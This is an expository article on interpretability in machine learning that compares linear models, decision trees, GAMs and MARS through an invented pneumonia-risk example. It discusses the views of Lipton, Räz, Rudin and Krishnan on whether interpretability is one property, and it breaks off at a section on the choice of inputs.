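# Interpretability as Several Properties: Parsimony, Simulatability, Accuracy, Stability and Contextual Relevance

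## Models, predictions and the black-box label

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can understand a model that a computer has fitted to data. Courts, banks and hospitals use such models to estimate who will reoffend, default on a loan or fall seriously ill, and many of the models give no reason for their estimates that a person could check. Writers often divide models into two groups, interpretable models and black boxes. This division is convenient, and much policy advice relies on it, but researchers disagree about whether it reflects one property of a model or combines several.

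### From data to a predictor

Most of the dispute concerns supervised learning, in which a computer learns from examples labeled with the right answer. A hospital might have records of ten thousand past patients, each listing inputs (age, temperature, blood pressure) and an output, such as whether the patient later needed intensive care. Using these records as training data, a learning algorithm searches for a function f whose prediction f(x), for a patient with inputs x, is close to the recorded output y. A loss function defines "close"; a common choice is the squared difference (y − f(x))², summed over all the records. The resulting function is called the predictor.

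*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) separates the algorithm, which does the tuning, from the predictor, which is a mathematical function. It reserves "model" for a whole family of functions, such as all the linear ones. Most authors use the word more loosely and also call a single trained member of the family a model. Arguments about interpretability usually concern models in that sense.

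A small error on the training data is weak evidence that a model will predict well on new data. Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, notes that a decision tree can fit any finite dataset perfectly if its growth is not limited. Developers therefore set some records aside, train on the rest and count the errors on the held-out data (the test set). This check can miss faults, because held-out records usually come from the same source as the training records and share their quirks. Molnar (2025), in the *Introduction* to a textbook on interpretable machine learning, mentions a classifier that separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and a whale detector that relied on artefacts in the audio files. Neither flaw lowered performance on the test set. Finding such a flaw requires learning what the model responds to.

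### Four kinds of model

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weight w₁ is how much the prediction changes when the first input rises by one and the others stay fixed. This amount is the same for every case. The intercept β is the prediction when every input is zero.

Consider an invented hospital, with invented patients and numbers. Its doctors want to predict the chance, in per cent, that a newly admitted pneumonia patient will need intensive care within a week. They record three inputs: age in years, breaths per minute, and confusion (1 if the patient is confused, 0 if not). Training yields this risk score:

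risk = −10 + 0.3 × age + 1 × breathing rate + 10 × confusion

For a clear-headed 70-year-old who takes 32 breaths a minute, the sum is −10 + 21 + 32 + 0, or 43 per cent.

A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no splits. The usual algorithm, CART (short for classification and regression trees), tries every input and every possible threshold, gives each side of the split the average outcome of the training cases that fall there, and keeps the split with the smallest error. It then repeats the search inside each part, and afterwards prunes branches that add too little accuracy for their size. For the same invented patients, a tree with two splits might look like this:

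```
Breathing rate 30 or more?
├── yes → 45%
└── no  → Age 65 or more?
          ├── yes → 30%
          └── no  → 15%
```

In symbols, f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ). Here the splits divide the patients into three regions, Rᵢ, and cᵢ is the prediction for region Rᵢ. I(x ∈ Rᵢ) equals 1 when the patient belongs to that region and 0 otherwise.

| Invented patient | Age | Breaths per minute | Confused | Linear score | Tree |
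|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 32 | no | 43% | 45% |
| B | 40 | 18 | no | 20% | 15% |
| C | 80 | 20 | yes | 44% | 30% |

The two predictors nearly agree on A and B. They differ on C because the tree has no split on confusion and predicts 30 per cent for every patient over 65 with a breathing rate below 30.

A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

f(x) = α + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

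One way to fit a GAM is to adjust each curve in turn while holding the others fixed, and to repeat this until the curves stop changing. In the invented hospital, the curve for age might stay flat until 50 and then climb steeply, a shape that no single weight can reproduce. Like the linear model, a GAM is additive, meaning that the effect of changing one input does not depend on the values of the others, so a reader can plot and study each curve alone. The tree is not additive, because in the diagram above age matters only for patients who take fewer than 30 breaths a minute. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), Molnar and colleagues recommend GAMs as a gradual transition from simple linear models to more complex ones.

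A neural network stacks many weighted sums on top of each other. With one intermediate layer the formula is

h = g(Wx + b), f(x) = c + v · h

Here W is a table of weights, b and v are lists of numbers, c is a single number, and g is a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of h is g applied to a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the last step is a weighted sum of those entries. Larger networks repeat the first step for each additional layer. The invented risk score has four adjustable numbers. A network for the same three inputs, with two intermediate layers of 100 units each, would have 10,601, and no single number would represent the effect of age. Molnar writes in the textbook's chapter *Methods Overview* that one prediction from a network of practical size can take millions of multiplications, and that no person could follow the exact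 route from input to output.

### Two ways to be a black box

The usual division classes linear models, small trees and GAMs as interpretable, and neural networks and large collections of trees as uninterpretable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defends a sharp version of this division. She considers a rule that would prohibit deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary.

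A model can be a black box because it is secret or because it is too complicated to understand, and publishing it solves only the first problem. Rudin's example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. She writes that its documentation indicates it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Publishing the weights of a large neural network would do very little to make it understandable. COMPAS still uses a lot of information. Rudin reports that it needs more than 130 factors, and calculates that if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of the questionnaires will contain an error. Its simplicity must therefore lie in the formula rather than in the number of inputs.

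Some kinds of checking are also possible when a model's formula is secret. Hundreds of hospitals in the United States use the Epic Sepsis Model version 2, a proprietary model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) compared its predictions with what happened in 227,091 hospital stays and found an area under the curve of between 0.82 and 0.92. This is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Performance varied a good deal between institutions, and the model raised many false alarms. This kind of test needs only the predictions and the outcomes. It can show that a model does worse in one hospital than in another, but not which part of the formula causes the difference.

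### Design and afterthought, whole and part

A model is interpretable by design when its makers restricted its form in advance so that people could understand it directly. They may cap the number of splits, or require that the predicted risk never falls as some input rises. Rudin describes a spectrum of such models, from those in which people understand how all the variables jointly relate to each other to those with only a light constraint on their form. A post-hoc explanation is a description of a trained model's behaviour produced by a separate method. Some of these methods do not use the model's internal workings. One such method shuffles the values of a single input among the patients and measures how much the error grows. A large increase indicates that the predictions depended on that input.

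The same decision tree can be either a model or an explanation of another model. Suppose the invented hospital had trained a neural network and then fitted the two-split tree to the network's predictions, as a summary for the staff. The tree would look the same on paper, but it could now misrepresent the network, perhaps for the patients who matter most. That could not happen if the hospital used the tree itself to make predictions. This is the main reason Rudin distinguishes sharply between interpretable models and explanations of black boxes.

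However, when a description is produced does not by itself determine whether it is faithful. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, describe a program that reads two neighbouring end points of a decision tree and reports what would have changed the prediction. For patient A, it would report that the predicted risk would have been 30 per cent rather than 45 if the patient had taken 29 breaths a minute rather than 32. The program is separate from the tree and runs after training, yet its statement is entirely true of the tree.

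It is also a local account, because it concerns one prediction. A global account covers the predictor's behaviour over all inputs, as the full tree diagram does. The two can differ greatly in size. Rudin imagines a lending model made up of hundreds of grounds for refusal, any one of which is enough. The whole model would take pages to print, but an applicant who meets one of those grounds needs to see only that one. For a linear model, the two accounts are nearly the same size, because each year of age adds 0.3 points for every patient, including patient A.

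Even here the categories overlap. Patient A's age contributes 21 points to the linear score. If the average patient is 60, age contributes 18 points on average, so A's age contribution is three points above average. Molnar observes that this difference is a Shapley value, which people normally compute with post-hoc methods designed for black boxes.

### Understanding a model and understanding the world

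Räz separates understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* a model. The first means understanding how the model's outputs vary with its inputs. The second means using the model to understand whatever the data came from, such as pneumonia or the housing market.

A well-known medical case shows the difference between understanding a model and understanding the disease it makes predictions about. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) describes a model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that a hospital could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The model was accurate, with an area under the curve of 0.857, but the researchers found that it gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. They had understood the model correctly, and the pattern was in the records because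 hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, so fewer of them had died. Anyone who concluded that asthma protects against pneumonia would have misunderstood the disease, and a hospital that acted on the prediction would have sent home people who needed care. Because the researchers could read and edit the model, they could remove the association before anyone used it.

Authors who write about interpretability differ in which of these aims they have in mind. Räz considers only the predictor, not the world. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, focus on the world, since they define their subject as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. A model could do well by one standard and badly by the other, as in the asthma case until someone supplied the missing history.

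### One property or several

The name of a model's family does not determine whether the model is interpretable or a black box. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) points out that a single-layer neural network can be the same function as a linear regression. Sokol and Vogt remark that a decision tree stays transparent however large it grows but stops being interpretable once it overwhelms its reader. Interpretable models may share one property, or the word "interpretable" may cover several properties that often, but not always, occur together. Five candidates recur in the work of different authors, under varying names.

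Parsimony is having few parts, such as the four numbers of the invented risk score or the two splits of the tree. Simulatability is how easily a person can work out the model's output for a given input, as with the short sum for patient A. Accuracy covers both how well a model's predictions match held-out data and how well an account of the model matches what it has learned. Stability is how little the predictions or the interpretation change under reasonable changes to the data or the training. Contextual relevance is whether what the model shows gives a particular audience insight into a particular problem, preferably in concepts that practitioners already use to describe it.

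## Why interpretability is not one yes-or-no property

People who object to dividing models into interpretable ones and black boxes often conflate three claims: that interpretability comes in degrees, that it has several dimensions, and that it depends on who is trying to understand the model. Each claim could be true even if the other two were false.

### Degrees, dimensions and audiences

Interpretability could be like length, which comes in degrees but has only one dimension and is the same for every observer. If only the number of splits in a decision tree mattered, a tree with two splits would be more interpretable to every reader than a tree with twenty.

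A property can also have several dimensions without coming in degrees. Rudin treats secrecy and complexity as two ways to be a black box, and each might be a yes-or-no question, so describing a model would take two answers. COMPAS would then count as secret but simple, and a large neural network with published weights as public but complex.

Interpretability could depend on the audience and still be a single yes-or-no property. Suppose a model counts as interpretable for a reader exactly when that reader knows what all its inputs mean. If the invented hospital added serum lactate to its risk score, the score would still be interpretable for the doctors but not for most of their patients.

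The claims also have different consequences for the usual division. If interpretability only came in degrees, people could still rank all models and choose a cutoff. If it has several dimensions, two models may have no ranking until someone decides how to weigh the dimensions against each other. If it depends on the audience, "this model is interpretable" is incomplete until the speaker says for whom. Specialists in data visualisation avoid blanket verdicts on types of chart, because a chart that suits one audience may be unfamiliar to another, and Sankaran thinks people should judge models the same way.

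### Lipton's argument

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers often called a model interpretable without defining the word. He reasoned that either they all shared an unwritten definition or the term had no settled meaning. After reading the literature, he concluded that it had no settled meaning and that people were using it for several distinct ideas.

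Lipton begins with the reasons researchers want interpretable models. Some want users to be able to trust the models, and some want hypotheses about causes, such as the link between smoking and lung cancer. Others want to know whether a model will still work when conditions change, to give a human decision-maker more information than a prediction alone, or to check that decisions are fair. In Lipton's view, these aims all reflect a gap between what developers measure (errors on held-out data) and what people care about once the model is in use.

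One model can serve some of these aims and fail others. Lipton gives the example of FICO, an American credit-scoring company that cites interpretability as a reason for training its models with logistic regression, a method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. But borrowers can improve their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as much as before, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. Although the formula is simple, its predictions may no longer be accurate once people react to it.

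The variety of motives for wanting interpretability does little by itself to show that it is more than one property. People want clean water for drinking, cooking and washing, but that does not make cleanness three properties. Lipton therefore needs his next premise, that researchers also disagree about which properties make a model interpretable.

He sorts these properties into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from it. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or its training. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the entire calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for instance because they can prove it will settle on a single solution.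 Post-hoc methods include written explanations, visualisations, accounts of single predictions, and comparisons with similar cases.

A small change to the invented risk score separates simulatability from decomposability. Let u be the patient's age plus the breathing rate, and let v be the age minus the breathing rate. The score then becomes

risk = −10 + 0.65 × u − 0.35 × v + 10 × confusion

For patient A, who is 70 and takes 32 breaths a minute, u is 102 and v is 38, and the result is still 43 per cent. The new formula gives the same prediction for every patient, has the same number of terms and takes hardly more work to calculate. But no doctor uses the sum of age in years and breaths per minute, so its weight of 0.65 has no medical meaning.

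Even weights on meaningful inputs can mislead. Lipton notes that a linear model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Human decisions can have post-hoc interpretability without transparency. Nobody can follow the process in a doctor's brain that leads to a diagnosis, so the doctor is not transparent. But the doctor can give reasons afterwards, which is usually what people mean when they call human decisions interpretable. Lipton warns that these reasons may not describe the process that produced the decision.

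His last premise is that linear models, rule lists and decision trees, which people usually consider interpretable, are not interpretable by nature. A linear model with a huge number of inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a linear model with 10,000 inputs has 10,001 adjustable numbers. A network that takes the hospital's three inputs and has one intermediate layer of two units has only 11, and a person could work out its prediction on paper.

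The linear model is easier to interpret than the network in one respect. Each of its 10,000 weights belongs to one named input, while the two units in the middle of the network may not correspond to anything in medicine. But Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which can work on nearly raw data. He cites his own work with colleagues on hospital records, where linear models approached the accuracy of a neural network only when they were no longer decomposable.

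Interpretability would still be a matter of degree if the label applied only to small linear models and small trees, as a defender of the usual division could reasonably argue. This restriction would exclude a model with 10,000 weights, but it replaces a division between families of models with a judgement of size. Size also doesn't explain why the rewritten risk score is worse than the original for a doctor who wants to know what the numbers mean, since the two scores have the same size, belong to the same family and make the same predictions.

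In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton argues that whether a linear model is interpretable depends on the definition. It is interpretable in the sense of being simple. It may be in the sense of giving verbal explanations, if someone adds a post-hoc method, but it is certainly not in the sense of explaining which processes in the world it depends on. He thinks the answers are nearly the opposite for a human decision-maker. He advises moving past the word "interpretable" and deciding which definitions matter.

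### Räz's narrower test

The variety in Lipton's account might come from the breadth of his topic, since researchers who care about fairness and researchers who study training procedures will naturally mean different things by "interpretability". Räz removes this source of variety by considering only the trained function, over all its inputs. He leaves out how training produced the function and how to explain single predictions. On his account, to understand a function is to grasp it, for example by changing an input and seeing what happens, or by anticipating its general behaviour from a picture.

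He tests this with linear models and small decision trees, which researchers widely regard as highly interpretable. If interpretability is one property, both should be interpretable for the same reasons.

Small decision trees and linear models share few mathematical features. Small trees are generally not linear, smooth or continuous, and their predictions can both rise and fall as an input increases. The only functions in both families are constants, such as a rule that gives every patient a risk of 28 per cent. This rule is both a tree without splits and a linear model in which every weight is zero.

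People also understand the two families differently. They understand a linear model through the form of its function, a weighted sum. Because the weights are the same for every patient, a reader can start from a single case and work up to the whole model.

A tree does not allow this inference. The reader needs to see how its splits divide the patients into regions and which prediction belongs to each region. For a 70-year-old, the invented tree's prediction jumps from 30 to 45 per cent when the breathing rate rises from 29 to 30 breaths a minute, and stays at 45 per cent at higher rates. The reader cannot infer from this the prediction for a 40-year-old who breathes slowly. Räz concludes that there are two paradigms of interpretability, one based on the form of the function and the other on the partition of the inputs.

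### MARS and its two kinds of simplicity

Räz examines whether a more general model could unite the two paradigms: multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, which Jerome Friedman published in 1991. MARS builds its function from bent lines. One such line, (x − t)₊, equals x − t when x is greater than t and zero otherwise, so its graph is flat up to t and then rises. Each has a mirror image, (t − x)₊, which falls until t and is flat afterwards.

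The algorithm starts with a constant. At every step it considers each mirrored pair of bent lines, multiplied by each term already in the model, and adds the pair of terms that reduces the error most. When the model reaches a preset size, the algorithm removes terms one at a time, always choosing the term whose loss does least harm. This leaves a series of ever smaller models, from which a final formula picks the best balance of fit and simplicity. The result has the form

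f(x) = β₀ + β₁h₁(x) + β₂h₂(x) + … + βₘhₘ(x)

where each h is a bent line or a product of bent lines. For the invented hospital, it might be

risk = 15 + 0.4 × (age − 50)₊ + 1 × (breaths − 20)₊ + 0.025 × (age − 50)₊ × (breaths − 20)₊

Patient A's risk is 15 + 8 + 12 + 6, or 41 per cent. The bends at 50 years and 20 breaths divide the patients into four regions, much as a tree's splits would. Patients below both bends all get 15 per cent, like patients at the same end point of a tree. Above the bends the risk rises steadily, as in a linear model. A reader can sort the terms into those that involve only age, only breathing or both, and plot each group separately. Räz thinks this sorting contributes most to making MARS interpretable.

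However, the formula that picks the final model still uses both paradigms. It penalises complexity, and Räz observes that it measures complexity as a sum of two parts, one for each paradigm. A model counts as more complex if it has more variables or more splits.

The weight a penalty gives to terms and bends can change which model counts as simpler. In an invented example, two models fit the data equally well. One has six terms and three bends, and the other has four terms and four bends. If a simplified penalty counts a bend the same as a term, the totals are nine and eight, so the model with four bends is simpler. If it counts each bend as three terms, the totals are fifteen and sixteen, so the model with three bends is simpler.

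Räz finds no theoretical justification for any particular trade-off. Developers can choose the trade-off that gives the most accurate predictions, but this does not show which model is easier to understand. MARS therefore keeps both kinds of simplicity, and its users decide how much weight to give each.

### Four dimensions without a common scale

Räz draws four dimensions of interpretability from his cases. Interpretability tends to fall as a model has more inputs, as the model gets bigger, as the effect of a single input becomes less linear, and as more inputs interact in more complicated ways.

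These dimensions sometimes agree. Deep neural networks usually have many inputs, many parameters, strongly nonlinear effects and interactions among many inputs at once, so Räz confidently rates their interpretability as low. The popular division is right about such extreme cases.

One model can be easier to understand than another in some respects and harder in others. A GAM has no interactions between variables, but each of its curves can take almost any shape, while MARS can include interactions but uses only simple shapes.

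Counting interacting inputs and ignoring the other dimensions would not resolve the conflict, because how much an interaction harms understanding depends on what kind of interaction it is. People can plot the joint effect of two inputs but not easily that of three or more. Yet Räz points out that interactions among three inputs can be easy to understand in a small tree. A tree that splits on breathing rate, then on age and then on confusion contains such an interaction, and its diagram is easy to follow because the interaction is only a series of yes-or-no questions.

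Räz bases his argument on the mathematical form of four kinds of model that predict a number, and he did not test how well people understand them. He gives good reasons to think that several features of a function affect how well people can grasp it, but only experiments can show how much each feature matters to a judge or a nurse.

### Could a threshold restore the yes-or-no answer?

Interpretability could come in degrees and still have a cut-off, just as the law sets a blood alcohol limit for drivers even though blood alcohol varies continuously. A model would then count as interpretable if and only if it reached a certain degree, d. Räz accepts that this would work in principle. But it would require a single degree of interpretability for the cut-off to apply to, and a principled reason for putting the cut-off at one place rather than another. His four dimensions make the single degree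 hard to find.

A defender of thresholds could set a separate limit for each dimension, an option Räz does not discuss. Every model would then pass or fail without a common scale, but some of the results would be odd. Suppose a hospital required at most ten inputs, at most eight splits and no interactions among more than two inputs. It would have to reject the small tree with a three-way interaction. It would also have to reject a tree that could choose among 500 inputs but splits on only two, even though, as Räz notes, readers can ignore every input on which a tree does not split. Making exceptions for these trees would mean weighing one dimension against another, which the separate limits were supposed to avoid.

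A threshold can still be useful. Regulators and purchasing departments need rules they can apply, and a hospital may have good practical reasons to label a tree interpretable only if it has eight splits or fewer. The label reflects that practical decision, not a difference in kind between trees with eight splits and trees with nine, and it hides the much larger difference between trees with two splits and trees with eight. A hospital with different staff or a different task could reasonably choose another limit.

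Some researchers still look for a single definition that would separate interpretable models from all others. For instance, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero et al., 2026) proposes to characterise the whole class of interpretable models mathematically.

### Krishnan's case for doing without the concept

In 2020, the philosopher Maya Krishnan went further than Lipton and questioned whether researchers need the concept of interpretability at all. Pedeferri (2021) summarizes her reasoning in *Against Interpretability*. Calling a model interpretable is roughly calling it understandable, which helps little until someone explains what it means to understand an algorithm. It is also unclear whether people should understand the prediction, the inner workings that led to it, or the reasons that would justify it. An account of the inner workings may not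 justify the prediction. Krishnan compares this to asking a person why they gave an answer and hearing a description of their neurons firing.

Krishnan's other argument is that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as reliable or fair decisions, and there may be other ways to achieve them. A hospital that worries about unequal treatment can compare a model's error rates across groups of patients without reading the formula, much as researchers tested the secret Epic sepsis model. Krishnan recommends concentrating on these goals, but says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

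Others have taken up the idea that interpretability matters for its uses. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opaque models are a problem in medicine insofar as they threaten two purposes: ensuring that a model works beyond its original setting, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. *EIS II*, a post about interpretability in AI safety, cites Krishnan in support of a very broad notion of interpretability, which counts any insight into a model as valid if it helps people learn or do something they want.

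Räz replies that a concept can cover varied cases without being ill-defined. Mathematicians prove different propositions by different methods but can still check whether a given proof is acceptable. Similarly, he argues, people understand a GAM by different means than they understand a tree, but in each case they can state clearly what they have understood. The analogy is only partly convincing, because mathematicians share a standard for all proofs, that each step must follow from what came before, and Räz names no comparable standard for when someone has grasped a function well enough. His reply works better against the charge that the word is meaningless than against the charge that it is vague.

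Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, call Krishnan's conclusion about the purpose of interpretability too quick. They write that interpretability may have some value of its own and may also be a useful means to many ends, as money is. But money serves many ends because people can exchange it for almost anything. If interpretability is several properties, each may help with some goals and not with others. For example, a short formula reduces the risk of clerical errors but does little for a patient who cannot understand its inputs.

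The asthma case gives a better reason to keep inspecting models. A hospital can test for unequal error rates because it already knows to worry about them. Caruana and colleagues had no such reason to suspect that their pneumonia model rated asthmatic patients as lower risk than others, and they found this by inspecting the model. A test aimed at a known goal can miss a fault nobody has thought of. Krishnan's advice is therefore sound where people can state and measure what they want, but weaker where they do not yet know what could go wrong.

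Fleisher is more optimistic, arguing for a unified account of transparency, interpretability and explainability, with understanding as the fundamental concept. This is compatible with much of what Räz found. Räz also defines interpretability through understanding and still ends up with two paradigms and four dimensions, so one concept can unite the field without providing a single scale for interpretability.

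### Rudin's line between models and explanations

Rudin insists on a sharp line, mainly between using an interpretable model and explaining a black box. Her arguments for this distinction do not depend on interpretability being one property.

She argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the black box. If it did so perfectly, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to rely on it.

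An explanation can match almost all of a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin illustrates this with models that predict whether a person will be arrested again. Many of them use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model built to explain the first could use race to reproduce its predictions fairly well, and a defendant could then be wrongly told that race was the reason. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS when it fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS also depended on race.

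Explanations can also leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. In Rudin's example, a picture of a dog, the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map supporting "transverse flute". Neither map shows how the network used the highlighted parts.

Rudin's other arguments are practical. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to consider this themselves. Some may not know that it is missing, but a published formula would let them see this. When something goes wrong with an explained black box, its users have to check both the black box and the model that explains it. Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. If she is right, the usual reason for accepting these problems no longer holds.

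These arguments are strongest against explanations that approximate a model, and they do not apply to the exact post-hoc statements about decision trees that Sokol and Vogt describe.

Rudin does accept a spectrum. Besides placing interpretable models between full transparency and a light constraint, she writes that interpretability depends on the domain and that there can never be a single definition of it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, develop this view. They compare measures of interpretability to measures of predictive performance, of which there are dozens, and consider a complete list of either kind futile. A small number of inputs helps when the data are a table of ages and diagnoses, they note, but hardly anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. They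 write the general task as finding the function f that minimises

average loss(f) + C × interpretability penalty(f), subject to an interpretability constraint on f

The penalty varies by degree, and the constant C sets how much accuracy the developers would give up to reduce it. The constraint is a yes-or-no condition. Both depend on the domain, so this formula combines degrees, dimensions and a threshold without assuming they are the same in every field.

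Rudin proposes a rule against deploying a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This creates a tension in her position, because an official enforcing the rule would have to decide which models count as black boxes. A network with millions of weights might be constrained so that its predicted risk never falls as the breathing rate rises. It would be a black box by her definition, but it would also satisfy one of the light constraints she includes in her spectrum of interpretable models. Rudin, Chen and colleagues partly resolve this by separating fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation people can understand, from partially interpretable ones, but the rule would still have to specify how much interpretability is enough.

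Rudin also suggests a weaker rule, under which organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The rule would require only a list of methods to try, and readers of the report could judge whether the extra complexity was worthwhile.

### Where the five properties come from

The table below combines five properties from several lists. No single list by Lipton, Murdoch and colleagues, Sankaran or Räz contains exactly these five, and some of the matches between lists are approximate. For example, Murdoch and colleagues treat stability as a precondition for trusting an interpretation, while Sankaran lists sensitivity as a principle in its own right. Räz deliberately leaves out accuracy and stability because he regards them as questions about how a model relates to the world.

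The table has no separate row for several items. Lipton's algorithmic transparency concerns training rather than the finished model. Murdoch and colleagues include modularity, meaning that people can interpret a meaningful part of a model independently of the rest. Sankaran includes the movement between local and global accounts. Räz's curved effects and interactions affect how hard it is to work out a prediction, but he does not list simulatability as a dimension.

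| Property | Lipton | Murdoch and colleagues | Sankaran | Räz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | Model size, as part of simulatability | Sparsity | Parsimony | Size of the model; number of inputs |
| Simulatability | Simulatability | Simulatability | Simulatability | Not a separate dimension |
| Accuracy | Not a separate property | Predictive accuracy; descriptive accuracy | Not a separate principle | Set aside |
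| Stability | A warning about fragile weights | Stability, as a precondition | Sensitivity | Set aside |
| Contextual relevance | Informativeness, as a motive; meaningful inputs, under decomposability | Relevancy; inputs based on domain knowledge | Partly, in the time a user needs to understand an output | Not a separate dimension |

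## Parsimony, or how few parts a model has

Parsimony is the easiest of the five properties to measure, because a computer can count a model's parts without anyone reading it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose automatic ways to score explanations, and 51 of them use some measure of the explanation's size. These counts are useful only if smaller models are easier to understand and people agree on what to count.

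### Several ways to count

For a linear model, developers usually count the non-zero weights, since an input with a weight of zero drops out of the sum. For a tree, they count the splits or the leaves, which are the end points. The invented hospital's tree has two splits and three leaves. For a GAM, they can count the curves plus any added terms for interactions between two inputs. The number of interaction terms can grow quickly, because 20 inputs form 190 pairs.

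A rule set is a collection of if-then statements, such as "if the patient is confused and over 65, then the risk is high". Its size depends on how many rules it has and how many conditions each rule contains. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) combines the two by adding up the lengths of all the rules. *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* (2020) uses the same sum, but treats it as only one component of interpretability.

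Counting rules and counting conditions can give different answers about which of two models is smaller. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) shows two rule lists that a program learned from records of edible and poisonous mushrooms. One list has 11 rules and 13 conditions, and most of its rules name a single property, such as a foul odour. The other has 7 rules but 35 conditions. Each list flags 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones, so they are equally accurate on these data.

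Description length measures every kind of part in bits. It adds the bits needed to write down the model to the bits needed to write down the data once the model is known. Suppose recording which of the invented hospital's 10,000 patients needed intensive care takes 6,000 bits without a model. A two-split tree might take 50 bits to write down and leave 4,500 bits of corrections, for a total of 4,550. A huge tree that makes no errors needs no corrections but might take 9,000 bits to write down. The minimum description length principle therefore favours the small tree.

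The total still depends on the code people use to write down the model. A short description can also be hard to use. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from Randall Munroe, in which a driver must take every left turn that does not lead to a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. These directions are very short, but the driver has to work out at each junction whether the rule applies.

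### How the lasso removes inputs

Developers can make a model smaller during training by adding a penalty to the loss function. The best-known example is the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed for linear models. In its penalty form, it chooses the weights that minimise

½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The first part is the squared error, summed over the training cases (the ½ only simplifies the algebra). The second part adds up the absolute values of the weights, except the intercept, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. When λ is zero, the lasso is ordinary regression, and as λ grows, more of the weights tend to become zero. Developers first rescale the inputs to have the same spread, because otherwise the penalty would depend on the units. Age in months, for example, would have a twelfth of the weight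 of age in years and so a twelfth of the penalty.

The lasso sets some weights to exactly zero because its penalty falls at a constant rate as a weight shrinks. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty by 0.1λ, just as moving it from 5.1 to 5 does. If the small weight improves the fit by less than that, the lasso removes it. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, so the step from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty by only 0.01λ. As a result, ridge regression makes weights small but rarely zero.

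Ryan Tibshirani, in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, gives exact formulas for the simplest case, in which the inputs are uncorrelated and suitably scaled. With λ = 1, three invented weights would change as follows:

| Weight without a penalty | Penalty on the number of non-zero weights | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

Only the penalty in the second column targets the count itself. It is hard to use because finding the best model may mean comparing every subset of the inputs, and 40 inputs have about a trillion subsets. The lasso is much easier to compute, which makes it a practical substitute for minimising the count. Minimising the count is in turn a substitute for making the model understandable.

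Robert Tibshirani used the lasso to predict the blood level of prostate-specific antigen from eight measurements of men who were about to have their prostates removed. The lasso, which penalises large weights, kept tumour volume, prostate weight and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles, and gave the other five measurements a weight of zero. The result is quicker to read than a model with eight weights. But he chose the strength of the penalty by estimating prediction error, without considering how well people understood the result.

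A variable with zero weight in the lasso may still be related to the outcome. Age had a weight of −0.15 in the ordinary regression and zero in the lasso. The zero means only that age added too little to the predictions of antigen levels to justify its penalty. Murdoch and colleagues recommend imposing sparsity when there is reason to believe that only a few factors matter, and warn against interpreting the selected weights if small changes to the data would change the selection.

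### The choice of inputs

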